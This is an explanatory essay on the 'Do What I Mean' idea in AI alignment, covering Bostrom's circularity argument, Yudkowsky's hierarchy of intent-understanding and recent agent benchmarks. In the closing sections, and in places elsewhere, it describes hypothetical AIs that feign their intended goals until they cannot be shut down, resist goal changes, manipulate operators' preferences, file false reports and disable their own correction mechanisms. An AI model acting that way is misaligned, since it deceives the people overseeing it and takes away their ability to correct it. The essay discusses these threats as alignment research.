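# Do What I Mean: Bostrom's argument and Yudkowsky's hierarchy of intent-understanding

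## Bostrom's argument about a goal to do what the programmers meant

Do What I Mean, or DWIM, is the idea of an AI that acts on the intended meaning of an instruction or goal instead of its literal wording. It is part of the debate about the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what people want. In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than humans, the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined DWIM as a possible goal for such a machine. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has sorted versions of the idea into six levels, with the user's idealised wishes at the top.

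*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) uses an imagined case to show how literal wishes can go badly wrong. A wheelchair user's elderly mother is inside a burning building, and the user owns a device that brings about any outcome its owner can specify, within the laws of physics. It doesn't accept English, so the user scans in a photograph of the mother and asks for her distance from the centre of the building to increase. The device fulfils the request when the gas main explodes and throws her broken body into the air. It also has a button for registering regret and steers away from outcomes in which the owner presses it, but a falling beam flattens the owner first. If the user forbids explosions, the mother instead falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The wish left out much of what the user wanted, including that she be alive and unhurt.

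The name comes from programming. Bostrom cites *Pilot*, the MIT doctoral thesis of the computer scientist Warren Teitelman (1966), which used the phrase for a minor feature of its pattern notation, a double dash that could stand for several symbols depending on the context. The DWIM that programmers remember came a few years later and corrected users' errors in the programming language Lisp. In an example from the *DWIM* chapter of the Interlisp-D Reference Manual, a user mistypes the command PRETTYPRINT as PRETTYPRNT. The software substitutes the correct spelling, displays the correction, and runs the command.

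Indirect normativity is Bostrom's name for giving an AI a procedure for finding its values instead of a list of them. His main example is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as a goal for a superintelligent AI. Under CEV, the AI does what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. It acts only where those improved wishes broadly agree.

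### From three candidate goals to a single clause

Bostrom reaches DWIM late in a chapter that grants the engineers a great deal. He supposes that they can already give a superintelligence any final goal they like, a final goal being what a system pursues for its own sake, and he asks which goal they should choose. (Getting the value into the machine in the first place is the problem he calls value loading. He takes it up in the chapter before and finds no method ready for use.)

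Bostrom argues for choosing a goal indirectly because people would probably choose badly. They may be wrong about morality, their own good, or even what they want. No ethical theory has the support of most philosophers; in the survey he cites, the most popular, deontology, had 25.9%. Even people who chose the right theory could get its details wrong. For example, someone certain that only pleasure matters would still have to decide whether two exact copies of a happy brain state count twice, and whether intense pleasures outweigh long ones. A superintelligence would presumably think better than its makers about most things, so Bostrom suggests letting it do some of this thinking.

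CEV is one way of doing that. Another is to tell the AI to do what is morally right and let it work out what that involves. Bostrom also considers a milder version, in which the AI chooses a morally permissible action that humanity's CEV would prefer. He worries that the last two could be fatal. Suppose the true ethics requires maximizing the balance of pleasure over suffering. Human brains are an inefficient way to produce pleasure, so an AI bound by that ethics might convert everything within reach, including people, into something that produces more of it.

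That leaves three candidates and no safe way to choose among them. Bostrom opens the section "Do What I Mean" (pages 220 and 221 of the first edition) by asking whether the AI could make this choice too. He frames this as a question of how lazy the designers can be. He is exploring the limits of delegation and does not present what follows as a finished solution.

Bostrom's first attempt is a goal that tells the AI to do whatever its makers would have had "most reason to ask" of it. If the best reasons favour CEV, the AI carries out CEV, and if they favour morality, it does what morality requires. The designers don't need to know which. But some philosophers hold that a person always has most reason to do what is morally best. If they are right, this goal is equivalent to the moral-rightness goal and carries the same risk that the AI kills everyone. The risk depends on this contested view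 about reasons and on what morality turns out to demand. To rule it out, the designers would have to settle both questions, which they had hoped to leave to the AI.

Bostrom's second objection to the same goal is that "most reason" is technical language, and people can misunderstand their own technical language. They might get exactly what they asked for and find that they would never have asked for it had they seen what it implied.

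So he tries a goal in informal language, "Take the nicest action", or failing that, one that is at least "super-duper nice". "Nice" can also mean polite or fastidious, which no one intends here. For the goal to work as intended, the AI has to recognise which sense the programmers meant and be motivated to act on it. Bostrom keeps these requirements separate because an AI could understand its makers perfectly and not care. An AI that met both would already be doing what the programmers meant, so the word "nice" adds almost nothing, and "good" or "wonderful" would work as well. Bostrom concludes that anyone who could code "Do What I Mean" in a general and powerful way might as well make it the entire goal.

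Yudkowsky had come close to this in the essay about the burning building. He wrote that the only safe genie is one that shares all of the wisher's standards of judgement, and that with such a genie there is no need to say anything. In a note of May 2024 he added that the essay is about how much an AI would have to value, not what it could understand. The essay differs from Bostrom in that its safe request is "I wish for you to do what I should wish for", where "should" goes beyond what the wisher had in mind.

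Katja Grace (2015) discussed the point about redundancy in *Superintelligence 24*, a discussion for an online reading group on the book. She asked whether a wish for the world to fulfil its potential and for all kinds of beings to thrive, with "Do what I mean" added, is substantially different from "Do what I want".

Bostrom's "almost nothing" suits "nice", a word that carries so little information that it probably adds little to the instruction to do what the speaker means. "Get my mother out of the building" adds more, because it tells a helper which of the speaker's many wishes is at stake just now. When "do what I mean" is the whole instruction, there is no other sentence whose intended meaning it could refer to. "What I mean" then has to stand for something like "what I want", and much of what Bostrom says next depends on that shift.

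### The clause inside the other goals

The goals Bostrom had been comparing already contained versions of the clause. Yudkowsky's definition of CEV ends with "interpreted as we wish that interpreted", and Bostrom's moral-permissibility goal ends with "Follow the intended meaning of this instruction". In an endnote, Bostrom suggests adding to the moral-rightness goal that the AI should read it charitably and revise it as its authors would have after more careful thought. A designer who prefers one of these goals to DWIM therefore still has to solve DWIM, at least for the sentence that states the goal.

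The example from CEV is weaker than it looks, and the permissibility goal is a clearer one. Bostrom treats the closing words of the CEV definition as a request for charitable reading, but Yudkowsky explained them as giving the procedure the ability to rewrite or entirely replace itself. The two readings overlap, since a procedure that can rewrite itself as people would wish can also repair a badly worded definition, but Yudkowsky was asking for a far larger power.

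Coding the clause is the hard part, and Teitelman's software suggests what a limited version looks like. In *History of Interlisp*, Teitelman recalled working one night at a teletype whose sticking keys kept doubling his letters. Any competent Lisp programmer looking over his shoulder would have known what he was trying to type, even without knowing what the program was for, so he saw no reason why the computer should not correct the errors. He dated the resulting software to 1970, while Xerox's *1983 Interlisp Reference Manual* gives 1968.

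When Lisp encountered a name it did not recognise, DWIM searched a list of names that fitted the context and scored how much each one differed from what the user had typed. If the match was very close, with only a doubled letter or two swapped letters, for example, DWIM made the correction without asking. Otherwise it offered the closest candidate for approval. If the user didn't answer, it eventually accepted or rejected the candidate based on how close the match was.

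This is a theory of typing slips, so it fails when the problem is something else. The *DWIM* entry in FOLDOC, an online dictionary of computing, describes an incident at the research centre Xerox PARC, where Teitelman had added DWIM to the command interpreter. A colleague typed "delete *$" to delete old backup files, whose names ended in a dollar sign. There were none, so DWIM reported that it was assuming he meant "delete *", which was the nearest command in spelling but one he would never have given. It began deleting every file on the disk, and he stopped it after about half a dozen.

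Bostrom needs an approach that works for any wish. As a first step, he suggests clarifying what "what we mean" refers to, perhaps by describing it in terms of choices. The AI would look to what people would choose if they had more time to consider the options, greater intelligence, more of the relevant facts, and other conditions that help their choices express what they mean when they say they want a friendly or beneficial AI.

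At this point, he writes, "we come full circle". A goal with no concrete content, which directs the AI to do what people would have wished in suitably idealised circumstances, is in essence CEV, so the attempt to avoid choosing between CEV and its rivals ends in choosing CEV.

It also brings back all the questions that CEV leaves open, such as whose wishes count and how much agreement the AI needs before it acts. Bostrom calls CEV the merest schematic. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to specify a goal of this general kind precisely. Christiano judged that it met a "not terrible" bar, meaning that it would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but did not think it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

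### Whether DWIM has to lead back to CEV

Bostrom says "it might help" to define "what I mean" by idealised choices, but he does not argue that meaning has to work this way. If it does, his conclusion follows almost immediately, because CEV is also defined by idealised choices. Even then, the argument would have a gap, because it starts from what the programmers meant and ends with what "we" would have wished, and the idealised wishes of a few programmers are not the same as the coherent volition of humankind.

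The larger doubt is about the idealising itself, which can have two different effects. In Yudkowsky's essay on CEV, Fred must pick one of two boxes and wants the one with a diamond in it. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If Fred knew this, he would ask for box B, and it is natural to say that this is what he wanted all along. Here, adding knowledge recovers something already in his mind.

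In Yudkowsky's harder case, someone asks Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, what the code of a friendly AI should look like. Fred would need years of teaching before he could answer. His answer would depend on how those years went, and today's Fred might not recognise the person he would become. It is hard to see how any of the possible answers could be what Fred means now.

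Bostrom's list of favourable conditions includes extra time, which may simply help people put their meaning into words, and greater intelligence, which may change what they want.

Suppose, then, that "meant" refers only to what the programmers had in mind when they wrote the goal. That is a fact about particular people at a particular time, which the AI could get right or wrong and which nothing the programmers later learned would change. On this reading, Bostrom's circularity does not arise. An AI could work out the intention from conversation, the programmers' notes and general knowledge of people, as human assistants routinely do, without any theory of what wiser programmers would choose. We can see that the man at Xerox PARC meant his backup files, and that there was nothing to delete because he had none, without imagining a wiser version of him.

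The narrow reading has to include the purpose behind a person's words as well as their conscious thoughts, because people have little in mind at any one moment. The wheelchair user was not thinking about gas mains, so if "had in mind" covers only conscious thoughts, the explosion is neither meant nor excluded. Yudkowsky explains that people fail even to consider the plans they would hate most, which is why a wish sounds safer to the person making it than it is. The purpose in this case is the mother's survival. A person's purposes can also rule out outcomes they have never thought about. Fred has never heard of a paperclip or a solar system, but Yudkowsky says he would not want anyone to build an AI that turned the solar system into paperclips.

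But the wisher's purposes don't settle every case either. Yudkowsky thinks the rescue is clearly acceptable if the family dog dies fetching help, though a rescue that spared the dog would be better. The wisher has never weighed whether it would still be acceptable if a convicted murderer died, or two did, or if every copy of a Bach fugue were destroyed. Some of these questions may not have an answer yet.

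An AI on the narrow reading could stop when it reaches a gap in what the wisher meant. Bostrom's permissibility goal similarly calls for a controlled shutdown if part of the instruction has no well-specified meaning. Yudkowsky likewise wanted a young AI to call a programmer, or suspend itself, when the wishes it was extrapolating became too chaotic. Alternatively, the AI could answer as the wisher would have after thinking the matter over. That is again an idealised choice, and an AI that keeps making such choices moves closer to CEV with each gap it fills.

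Gaps in what the programmers meant matter more for some jobs than for others. A limited task has few of them, and there is usually someone to ask. But Bostrom is discussing a final goal for a machine that may shape the whole human future, and he stresses how unfamiliar that situation is. The programmers would have considered almost none of the important cases. An AI that stopped at each one would get little done, so it would need a rule for filling the gaps. Bostrom's circularity argument is therefore much more convincing against DWIM as the whole goal of a superintelligence than against DWIM as a way of following instructions.

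Petersen (2016), replying to Bostrom in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that an AI would fill such gaps in a way that brings it close to CEV. He begins with the designers' intentions. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves much open, such as whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper. The AI would have to learn the details by looking for coherence among its beliefs and possible goals. Petersen thinks it would treat its designers as earlier links in the same chain of purposes, consider why they wanted paperclips, and settle on making useful ones. The argument so far describes DWIM on the narrow reading.

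The rest of Petersen's argument is about personal identity. Software can be copied and split, so an AI would see no sharp line between its own goals and its designers', or between its designers' goals and everyone else's. It would therefore look for coherence among everyone's goals, which Petersen considers quite close to CEV. If that premise about identity is wrong, the AI would pursue only what its designers wanted, and one of his examples is a designer who wants revenge on a former boss. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically turn out ethical at about 30%, and his argument does not cover goals simple enough to need no learning. It does not show that the narrow reading leads to CEV by itself.

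The narrow reading would also preserve the programmers' mistakes, even if they had thought of every case. Bostrom notes that medieval Europeans considered watching prisoners being tortured to death respectable entertainment, and that law and custom fully supported slavery in the American South a century and a half ago. Programmers in either society who asked for a nice AI would have meant a kind of niceness that allowed these practices, and an AI faithful to their meaning would have allowed them too. Bostrom turned to indirect normativity to avoid permanently fixing one generation's convictions.

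A defender could answer that people who say "nice" mean real niceness, whatever it turns out to be, rather than their current opinions about it, and that they would welcome correction. That is plausible for many speakers. But if the original intention includes a wish for correction, the AI needs some way to tell which corrections the programmers would have accepted.

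## Yudkowsky's six levels of understanding the user

To tell which corrections a person would accept, an AI needs a model of that person, which can be crude or extremely detailed. Yudkowsky graded the possibilities in *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, an entry on Arbital, an online encyclopedia where he wrote about AI alignment. Bostrom treated Do What I Mean as a goal to put into a machine, whereas Yudkowsky describes it as an aligned AGI's ability to produce better plans by explicitly modeling what its user wants or believes. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do most kinds of work.)

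This definition assumes that the AI is already aligned at the first level. Yudkowsky's levels measure understanding but not motivation, Bostrom's other requirement, so a system could have the most detailed model of its user on the scale and still use it against them.

Most of the levels describe a Task AGI, Yudkowsky's term for a general AI that carries out limited jobs for its users. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) contrasts it with what Bostrom calls a sovereign, an AI that makes long-term plans and directs itself. A Task AGI should be able to paint all cars pink without going on to fill its part of the universe with pink cars.

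A user who gives an AI a task has to communicate both the task and everything they would hate to see happen along the way. The AI has to find an acceptable plan, and the user has to be able to confirm that it is acceptable by asking questions. In *Safe plan identification and verification*, Yudkowsky treats this as a single problem, separate from others such as corrigibility, a system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. The hierarchy addresses this problem by offering ways to reach a safe plan with less back-and-forth.

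The hierarchy entry is undated but probably comes from spring 2016. Yudkowsky last updated the entry on safe plans, which lists the hierarchy beneath it, on 24 March 2016, nine days after he posted the open problems. New entries may appear in such lists without anyone editing the page, so the hierarchy could be somewhat later.

### From vetting everything to reporting surprises

Yudkowsky's example is an order to cure cancer. At the lowest level, the AI has no understanding of human intentions. It might propose a plan that removes the cancer and kills the patient, because it doesn't start out knowing that the user wants her to live. The user can veto that plan, but has to check every possible effect of every plan separately, and won't catch a harm they fail to think of. The wisher in the burning building had the same difficulty, and couldn't review the device's plan first.

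The names of the next four levels are easier to follow when read as orders from the user ("I") to the AI ("you"). Under "Do What You Don't Know I Dislike", the AI may do anything it has no reason to think the user would mind. This requires background knowledge of some human goals, or of which parts of the world people consider significant. Yudkowsky's AI now knows in general terms that health matters, so its plan for removing the cancer includes sealing off any blood vessels it cuts. The user still vets the plan but needs fewer questions to reach an acceptable one.

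An AI that knows only what people generally want will miss what is particular to one person. Suppose, to extend Yudkowsky's example, that the patient refuses blood transfusions on religious grounds. An AI that knows only that people want to be healthy would order the blood, and the user would have to notice the mistake.

"Do What You Know I Understood" requires the AI to model what people believe. It compares what its users expect a plan to do with its own predictions, and reports the differences. Yudkowsky gives no example for this level, but the cancer case can be extended to it. Suppose the doctors approve a drug and expect an ordinary recovery, while the AI predicts that the drug will leave the patient deaf. The AI tells the doctors about the deafness they overlooked, and they and the patient decide whether to go ahead, so the AI doesn't have to know how much she values her hearing.

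The AI at this level reports surprises instead of guessing at wishes because it can find a mismatch between its own forecast and the doctors' beliefs without judging which outcome is better. If its model of those beliefs is wrong, it gives a needless warning or misses a necessary one. Neither error changes the plan, whereas a wrong guess about the doctors' wishes could.

A very capable planner will foresee countless things its users don't, down to the fate of individual cells, and it can't report them all. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists deciding what to ask about and not manipulating the user as two standard difficulties with having an AI consult its user. To choose which surprises are worth reporting, the planner needs some of the previous level's sense of what matters to people. And if everyone foresees a harm, the planner won't report it as a surprise, however much the patient would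 object to it.

### From the user's motives to idealised wishes

At the "Do What I Know I Mean" (DWIKIM) level, the AI has a psychological model of its users that predicts their behaviour well enough to be informative about their preferences. In the Arbital entry's example, the AI reads a dump of online writing, builds a model of human psychology, and guesses that the user wants the cancer cured because they altruistically want the patient to be healthier.

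Knowing the motive helps with cases that no list of significant things covers. Yudkowsky's account ends with the AI guessing the motive, but suppose the patient is 90 and the tumour is growing so slowly that surgery would harm her more than the tumour would. An AI that understood the request as a wish for her health could propose leaving the tumour alone. The user would then need to check the AI's guess about the motive as well as its medical reasoning. The guess could be wrong because behaviour is imperfect evidence of what people want, as with a smoker who buys cigarettes every day but may badly want to stop.

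This level is close to the narrow reading of "what the programmers meant", which includes the purpose behind their words. At the next level, "Do What I Don't Know I Mean" (DWIDKIM), the AI goes beyond that reading by extending its model of the user a few steps and noticing when further knowledge might change their mind. Such an AI would help Fred, who asked for box A when the diamond was in box B.

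To extend the cancer example, again beyond what the entry says, suppose the user orders chemotherapy and the AI learns from a blood test that the patient is pregnant. It predicts that the user would call off the treatment. Yudkowsky advises that, unless people trust the model a great deal, the AI should warn the user rather than act on what it thinks they would have said. The prediction may be wrong even if the blood test is right, because the patient and her doctors may decide that waiting is too dangerous. Once they know about the pregnancy, the AI can ask what they want instead of predicting it. The user can then check the new fact and make the decision, though the AI still influences that decision by choosing which facts to mention.

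The top level is extrapolated volition, in which the AI does what it thinks the user would have told it to do if the user were as smart as the AI. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this idea to everyone instead of a single user.

An AI that does this might not carry out the order to cure one patient. A user that intelligent might have asked for a vaccine, or for work on a disease that kills more people, and the AI would do that instead. Yudkowsky doesn't take the example this far, but it shows that the user may have no way to tell if the extrapolation goes wrong. They can't check the result against their own wishes, because the AI has deliberately gone past them, and the wiser person who could confirm the answer doesn't exist.

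Bostrom's full-circle argument goes from what people mean to this level in one step. On Yudkowsky's scale, the AI could stop in between, working out what might change a person's mind and then telling them.

### The risks of a better model

Yudkowsky lists six risks of moving up the scale. One is that the AI's goal becomes very complicated. If the model of the user's wishes produces some plans that nobody fully supervises, the model is in effect a large and intricate set of preferences, which is harder to train than a simple task and more likely to break.

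His partial remedy is to use the model only to flag plans the AI made by other means. For example, a system with no understanding of intentions could design the cancer treatment, and a separate model of the user could flag the transfusion as something the patient would refuse. If the model misses something, the user is no worse off than at the lowest level, as long as they still read the plans.

The remedy does less to reduce the other risks, because the detailed model still exists. A system that can predict people accurately is closer to being able to deceive its programmers if something else goes wrong with it. The definition assumes an aligned AI, but here Yudkowsky is considering what the ability would do in a system whose alignment had failed.

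The AI's model of a person might also be a mind that can be wronged. Bostrom calls moral harm inside an AI's own computations mindcrime, and according to Arbital's entry on the subject, the best predictive model of a person may itself be a person. An efficient AI might work with probabilities over many possible humans instead of simulating a specific one, but even those calculations could contain enough of a mind to be conscious. The AI might also consider many possibilities for each human, so such minds could far outnumber actual people.

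Extrapolated volition makes this problem worse because it explicitly calls for detailed models of people. It also can't easily be used to solve the problem, because an AI working out what humanity would say about consciousness after a thousand years of thought is unusually likely to create conscious minds in the process.

Two risks concern the system's effect on its users. The first is that an AI may have to show users ideas that are dangerous to see in order to consult them about their extrapolated wishes. Yudkowsky imagines it reporting that a sufficiently superhuman version of the user would want to stare at a glowing spiral for two minutes, and asking whether that seems a valid argument. A flagging system could have the same problem, since its flags also show people ideas. The second risk is moral hazard, which arises even if the system works as intended. Yudkowsky gives it a single sentence,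 about programmers whose wishes come true at once without effort or danger. The worry is presumably that people grow careless, or worse, when power comes so easily.

### When the user stops checking

The remaining risk is complacency. Arbital's *Valley of Dangerous Complacency* illustrates it with robotic cars. If a car makes the right decision 99% of the time, its owner has to grab the wheel daily and stays alert. If it is right 100% of the time, the owner can safely relax. But if it is right 99.99% of the time, the owner has to intervene on only one day in a hundred. Watching it is unrewarding, the owner's driving skills decline, and after a couple of months the car crashes.

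The same can happen with an AI that interprets requests. The share of requests that end badly is the share the AI misreads multiplied by the share of those errors that the user misses. Suppose an AI misreads 10% of requests and its wary user catches 99% of the errors, so 1 request in 1,000 goes wrong. If a better AI misreads only 1%, but its user has relaxed and catches half of the errors, then 5 in 1,000 go wrong, five times as many as before.

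To do as well as the first pair, the second user would have to keep catching 90% of the errors. The remaining errors may be harder to catch, because a better AI has probably stopped making the obvious ones. If the user checked nothing, the AI would have to misread no more than 1 request in 1,000 to match the first pair.

Yudkowsky contrasts 99% reliability with 99.999999%. He thinks users may be tempted to skip the check, or to let the AI do whatever it thinks they meant, when the AI is only 99% reliable. Over 1,000 unchecked requests, the expected number of failures is 10 at 99% and 0.00001 at 99.999999%. A user can't easily tell the two apart from experience, because even at 99% the chance of 50 good results in a row is about 60%, assuming the errors are independent.

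### What current agents do with unstated requirements

Researchers have begun to test how AI agents handle what users leave out. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) gave 16 language models 205 simple-sounding requests to carry out on an iPhone simulated by another model. An agent passed only if it met every requirement on a list it couldn't see.

Some of the requests test Yudkowsky's second level. An agent that deletes old documents to free up space should know that people mind losing active projects or files with no backup. Other requests test the fourth level, where the agent must understand the purpose of the request. One user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so they can listen to a podcast together with one earbud each. A good agent realises that each listener should hear the full sound, so it switches the phone to mono and centres the balance.

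The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the scenarios. This probably understates how it would do on everyday requests, since Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed and another had passed. The agents also couldn't ask the user questions. When agents met some requirements but not others, a common fault was acting without first searching the phone for relevant information, so an agent that knows backups matter may still fail to check for one.

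Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment, *AM-Bench*, and also recorded whether agents asked for clarification, although nobody answered them. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, one complete and six with a vague or missing goal, context or set of rules. Five models attempted them in each of four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and tools), for 20,160 runs in total.

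| Instructions | Completed the task | Obeyed the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Rules vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

This is a harsh test of the second level, because the scoring included rules that nobody had told the agents. A sensible assistant might guess that it should stay away from secret credentials, but a person might also have unknowingly broken some of the other rules. The 4.7% therefore doesn't show that the agents lacked an ordinary sense of what people dislike.

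The results on asking are more worrying. Huang and colleagues estimated what would have happened if every agent that asked had received complete instructions. When the goal was missing, the share of fully successful runs would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6%. When the rules were missing, it would have risen only from zero to 3.2%, largely because the agents rarely asked about rules. They were much more likely to ask about a missing goal.

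Research agents, which search the literature and write long reports, also tend to proceed without asking when a request is unclear. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, gave three of them questions with the scope, technical terms or preferences removed or made vague. The agents usually showed no sign of noticing, and when they did notice, they generally stated an assumption and continued. Their reports met the original need less well, but for the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the sources supported the claims about as often as they did with the original questions.

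That is a failure at the third level, where an AI would point out that the report may not cover what the user expects. A complacent user could easily miss it, because the citations are correct even though the report answers a different question.

Training can make agents ask more questions. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked before answering 85.6% of the vague instructions in the IN3 test set. For vague and clear instructions combined, it was right about whether to ask in 83.95% of cases.

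## Why understanding an intention is not enough to act on it

An agent can learn what people intend and still do something else. In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines programmers who give a superintelligent AI the final goal "Make us happy". The AI implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains. He adds that a more efficient AI might upload everyone to a computer and replay a recorded minute of ecstasy for ever. Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation, because the outcome meets the stated goal but defeats its purpose.

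Bostrom accepts that a superintelligence may well know that nobody meant this. But its final goal is to make people happy, so knowing what the programmers meant is useful to it only as a means to that goal. For example, it might work out what they meant so that it could pretend to have the goal they intended until they could no longer shut it down.

Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, uses contraception as an analogy. People understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they don't conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. The analogy is loose, since natural selection intends nothing, but it shows that a mind can understand the process that made it without adopting that process's "aims".

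Bostrom argues in chapter 12 that programmers can't safely wait until an AI understands people well and then tell it to care. An AI with almost any final goal has a reason to stop people from replacing that goal, because a later version with a different goal would do less to achieve the present one. Early on, the system is too simple to grasp what its programmers mean. By the time it can, it may also be able to resist them. They have to load the goal before it can resist, and Bostrom took seriously the possibility that an AI would improve itself so fast that they had little time.

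### Making the programmers' meaning the goal

One way to avoid the timing problem is to give the AI a description of its goal before it can understand what the description refers to. Bostrom imagines someone writing down a set of values and sealing the paper in an envelope. The AI's final goal is to realise whatever values the envelope contains. It doesn't know these values at first, but its final goal stays the same as it becomes more capable and learns more about them.

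He also gives a mathematical version, which builds on work by Daniel Dewey. The AI chooses the action *a* that maximises:

Σ_w P(w | E, a) × Σ_U U(w) P(V(U) | w)

*w* is a complete way the world could be, and *E* is the AI's evidence so far. P(w | E, a) is the probability of *w* given that evidence and the action *a*. *U* is a utility function, and U(w) is the score it gives *w*. V(U) is the statement "U is what the programmers meant", and P(V(U) | w) is the probability that it is true if *w* is the actual world. The first Σ sums over all possible worlds and the second over all candidate utility functions.

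Bostrom lets the designers choose the criterion V. If they choose what the programmers meant, the rule becomes a form of DWIM. The AI then scores each world by every goal the programmers might have meant, giving more weight to the more likely goals.

Suppose the AI thinks there is a 0.1 probability that its programmers meant "smiles" and a 0.9 probability that they meant "wellbeing". To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each action leads to one known world and no action changes these probabilities.

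| Action | Score if they meant "smiles" | Score if they meant "wellbeing" | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force everyone to smile | 100 | −100 | −80 |
| Cure a disease | 20 | 50 | 47 |

Forcing smiles has an expected score of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (−100) = −80, and curing the disease has an expected score of 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 50 = 47, so the AI cures the disease. It would force smiles only if the probability of "smiles" rose above about 0.65.

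The AI would do even better by asking. If it could count on a truthful answer, it would force smiles in one case and cure the disease in the other, for an expected score of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 50 = 55. It would therefore give up as much as 8 points to find out what the programmers meant. In chapter 8 the AI wanted that information to deceive them, whereas here it needs it to pursue its own final goal.

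If V refers to what people want today, the AI could change the probabilities by changing what people want. If a persuasion campaign raised the probability of "smiles" to 0.9, forcing smiles would score 80, more than the AI could get by asking. Soares warns that a system may rate such manipulation highly because it makes the operator's preferences easier to satisfy. Forbidding the system to influence the operator would not solve this, since even a clarifying question has some influence. Tying V to what the programmers meant when they wrote the goal removes the incentive but preserves their mistakes.

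The rule also requires scoring the candidate goals on a common scale. If every "smiles" score were 100 times larger, forcing smiles would come out at 910 and curing the disease at 245, even though the AI would be no more confident that anyone meant "smiles".

Even after the scores are settled, someone has to define V inside the system. Soares sketches a "do what I mean" architecture in which designers would mark one part of the AI's world model as the operator, write rules for extracting the operator's preferences from it, and let those preferences adjust how the AI rates outcomes.

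The AI has to keep identifying the operator correctly as its model of the world changes. In Soares's simpler example, programmers want diamond and define it by how carbon atoms bond. The AI then adopts a theory of physics built from protons, neutrons and electrons, and the code that looks for atoms finds none. The AI could fail to identify the operator in the same way when it stops modelling a person as a tidy set of preferences and starts modelling them as a changeable creature made of cells.

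The operator's reactions are also a poor guide to their preferences. Soares imagines an operator whose friend must go into hiding. The AI abandons the friend somewhere dangerous, uses the resources it saved to improve the operator's life, and reports that the friend is safe. The false report delights the operator, so V has to depend on what actually happened to the friend rather than on the operator's reaction.

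The remaining problem is to build a machine that follows the rule. Soares considers a learner that acts on its current ratings of outcomes while another part of the program corrects those ratings. If the learner gives high ratings to cheap animatronic figures that imitate happy people, and foresees that more data would lower those ratings, it might remove the part that corrects them. Bostrom's rule avoids this in theory, because the uncertainty is part of the goal and learning is worth those 8 points. But developers shape today's models largely by rewarding good outputs, and they cannot guarantee that the resulting model decides by a formula they chose.

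### Whether a machine could knowingly defy its designers

Rob Bensinger's essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care" (2013) gave this side of the argument its slogan. He argues that a machine clever enough to be dangerous may be clever enough to work out how to make itself safe, but will do so only if it already cares about safety. People must therefore make a superintelligence care about safety before they can leave the problem for it to solve. Bensinger worries about a machine that faithfully pursues the goal in its code, rather than the disobedient servant the title suggests.

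Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, finds such a machine incoherent. It would know that its plan came from bad programming and that the results would be catastrophic, yet it would go ahead because its designers had hardwired it to. He calls the assumption behind this picture the "doctrine of logical infallibility". He thinks that if anyone did build the machine, it would point out the fault and suggest a repair. He concedes that some planning mechanisms would produce the behaviour Bensinger fears, but argues that they would produce nonsense throughout the machine's development, so it would never learn enough to outsmart humanity.

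An AI that pursues smiles and then discovers that people meant wellbeing has learned something true about people, but its pursuit of smiles was not an error about the world. It would treat that goal as a fault only if it also had the goal of serving its designers' intent, and whether it has that further goal is the point in dispute. An AI that clings to refuted beliefs will predict the world badly, but one that keeps pursuing smiles can still reason well about everything else, since sound physics and psychology are useful for producing smiles.

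Loosemore is more persuasive about engineering. He would replace the single privileged goal with many contextual constraints, so that a plan would fail if it conflicted with most of what the system knew about people. The machine's knowledge of what people meant could then affect what it did. Bensinger could accept this, because the designers would have built the connection between knowledge and action themselves. Bensinger's argument shows that a machine can understand its makers without caring about what they meant, but it doesn't show that most of the machines people are likely to build would be like that.

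### What language models change

Nobody writes a language model's goal by hand, and Matthew Barnett, who has written widely on AI forecasting, thinks the debate should pay more attention to how these models behave. He argued that models of GPT-4's generation carried out instructions as people intended them, let people shut them down, and did not pursue long-term goals unless someone trained them to. He complained that when he called these models good news, people kept replying that nobody had ever doubted an AI would *understand* human values, although his claim was about what the models did. He concluded that alignment was looking easier than many had expected, but not that anyone had solved it.

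However, Bostrom had predicted that weak systems would behave well. In his "treacherous turn" scenario, AI becomes safer as it becomes smarter, until it is strong enough not to need its makers' approval. Barnett answered that today's models don't seem to be pretending. But Bostrom's scenario doesn't require pretence. An AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy may sincerely please the sponsor by ordinary means for years, then become clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Barnett's evidence came from models with few such options. One of his critics called them only "a tiny bit agentic", which no longer describes the leading models fairly.

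John David Pressman's essay "Varieties of Doom" began a second dispute in late 2025. Pressman wrote that, contrary to Bostrom, AIs would probably understand what we mean by our goals before they became superintelligent, and he cited the passage about happiness from chapter 8. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, correctly pointed out that Bostrom grants in that passage that the AI may understand what we mean.

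Pressman later clarified that his point was about timing. The programmer in Bostrom's book has to define "happiness" in a computer language whose basic terms are things like mathematical operators and memory addresses. The machine develops a good concept of happiness only later, when its goal is already in place. A language model picks up a detailed concept of happiness from human writing before its developers train it to behave as an assistant, so they could use that concept to specify a goal. Pressman doesn't think this works automatically, and he expects bad results from naively training a system to score well against such a concept. He thinks the problem has gone from practically impossible to "merely tricky". Other participants doubted that anyone could extract the exact concept from a network and make it another system's goal.

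Language models are therefore strong evidence against the idea that a machine will grasp ordinary human meaning only once it is too powerful to correct. Developers today can retrain a model that already understands a great deal, which eases the timing problem. Language models also support Barnett's claim that a general system can be trained to follow most everyday instructions as people intend them.

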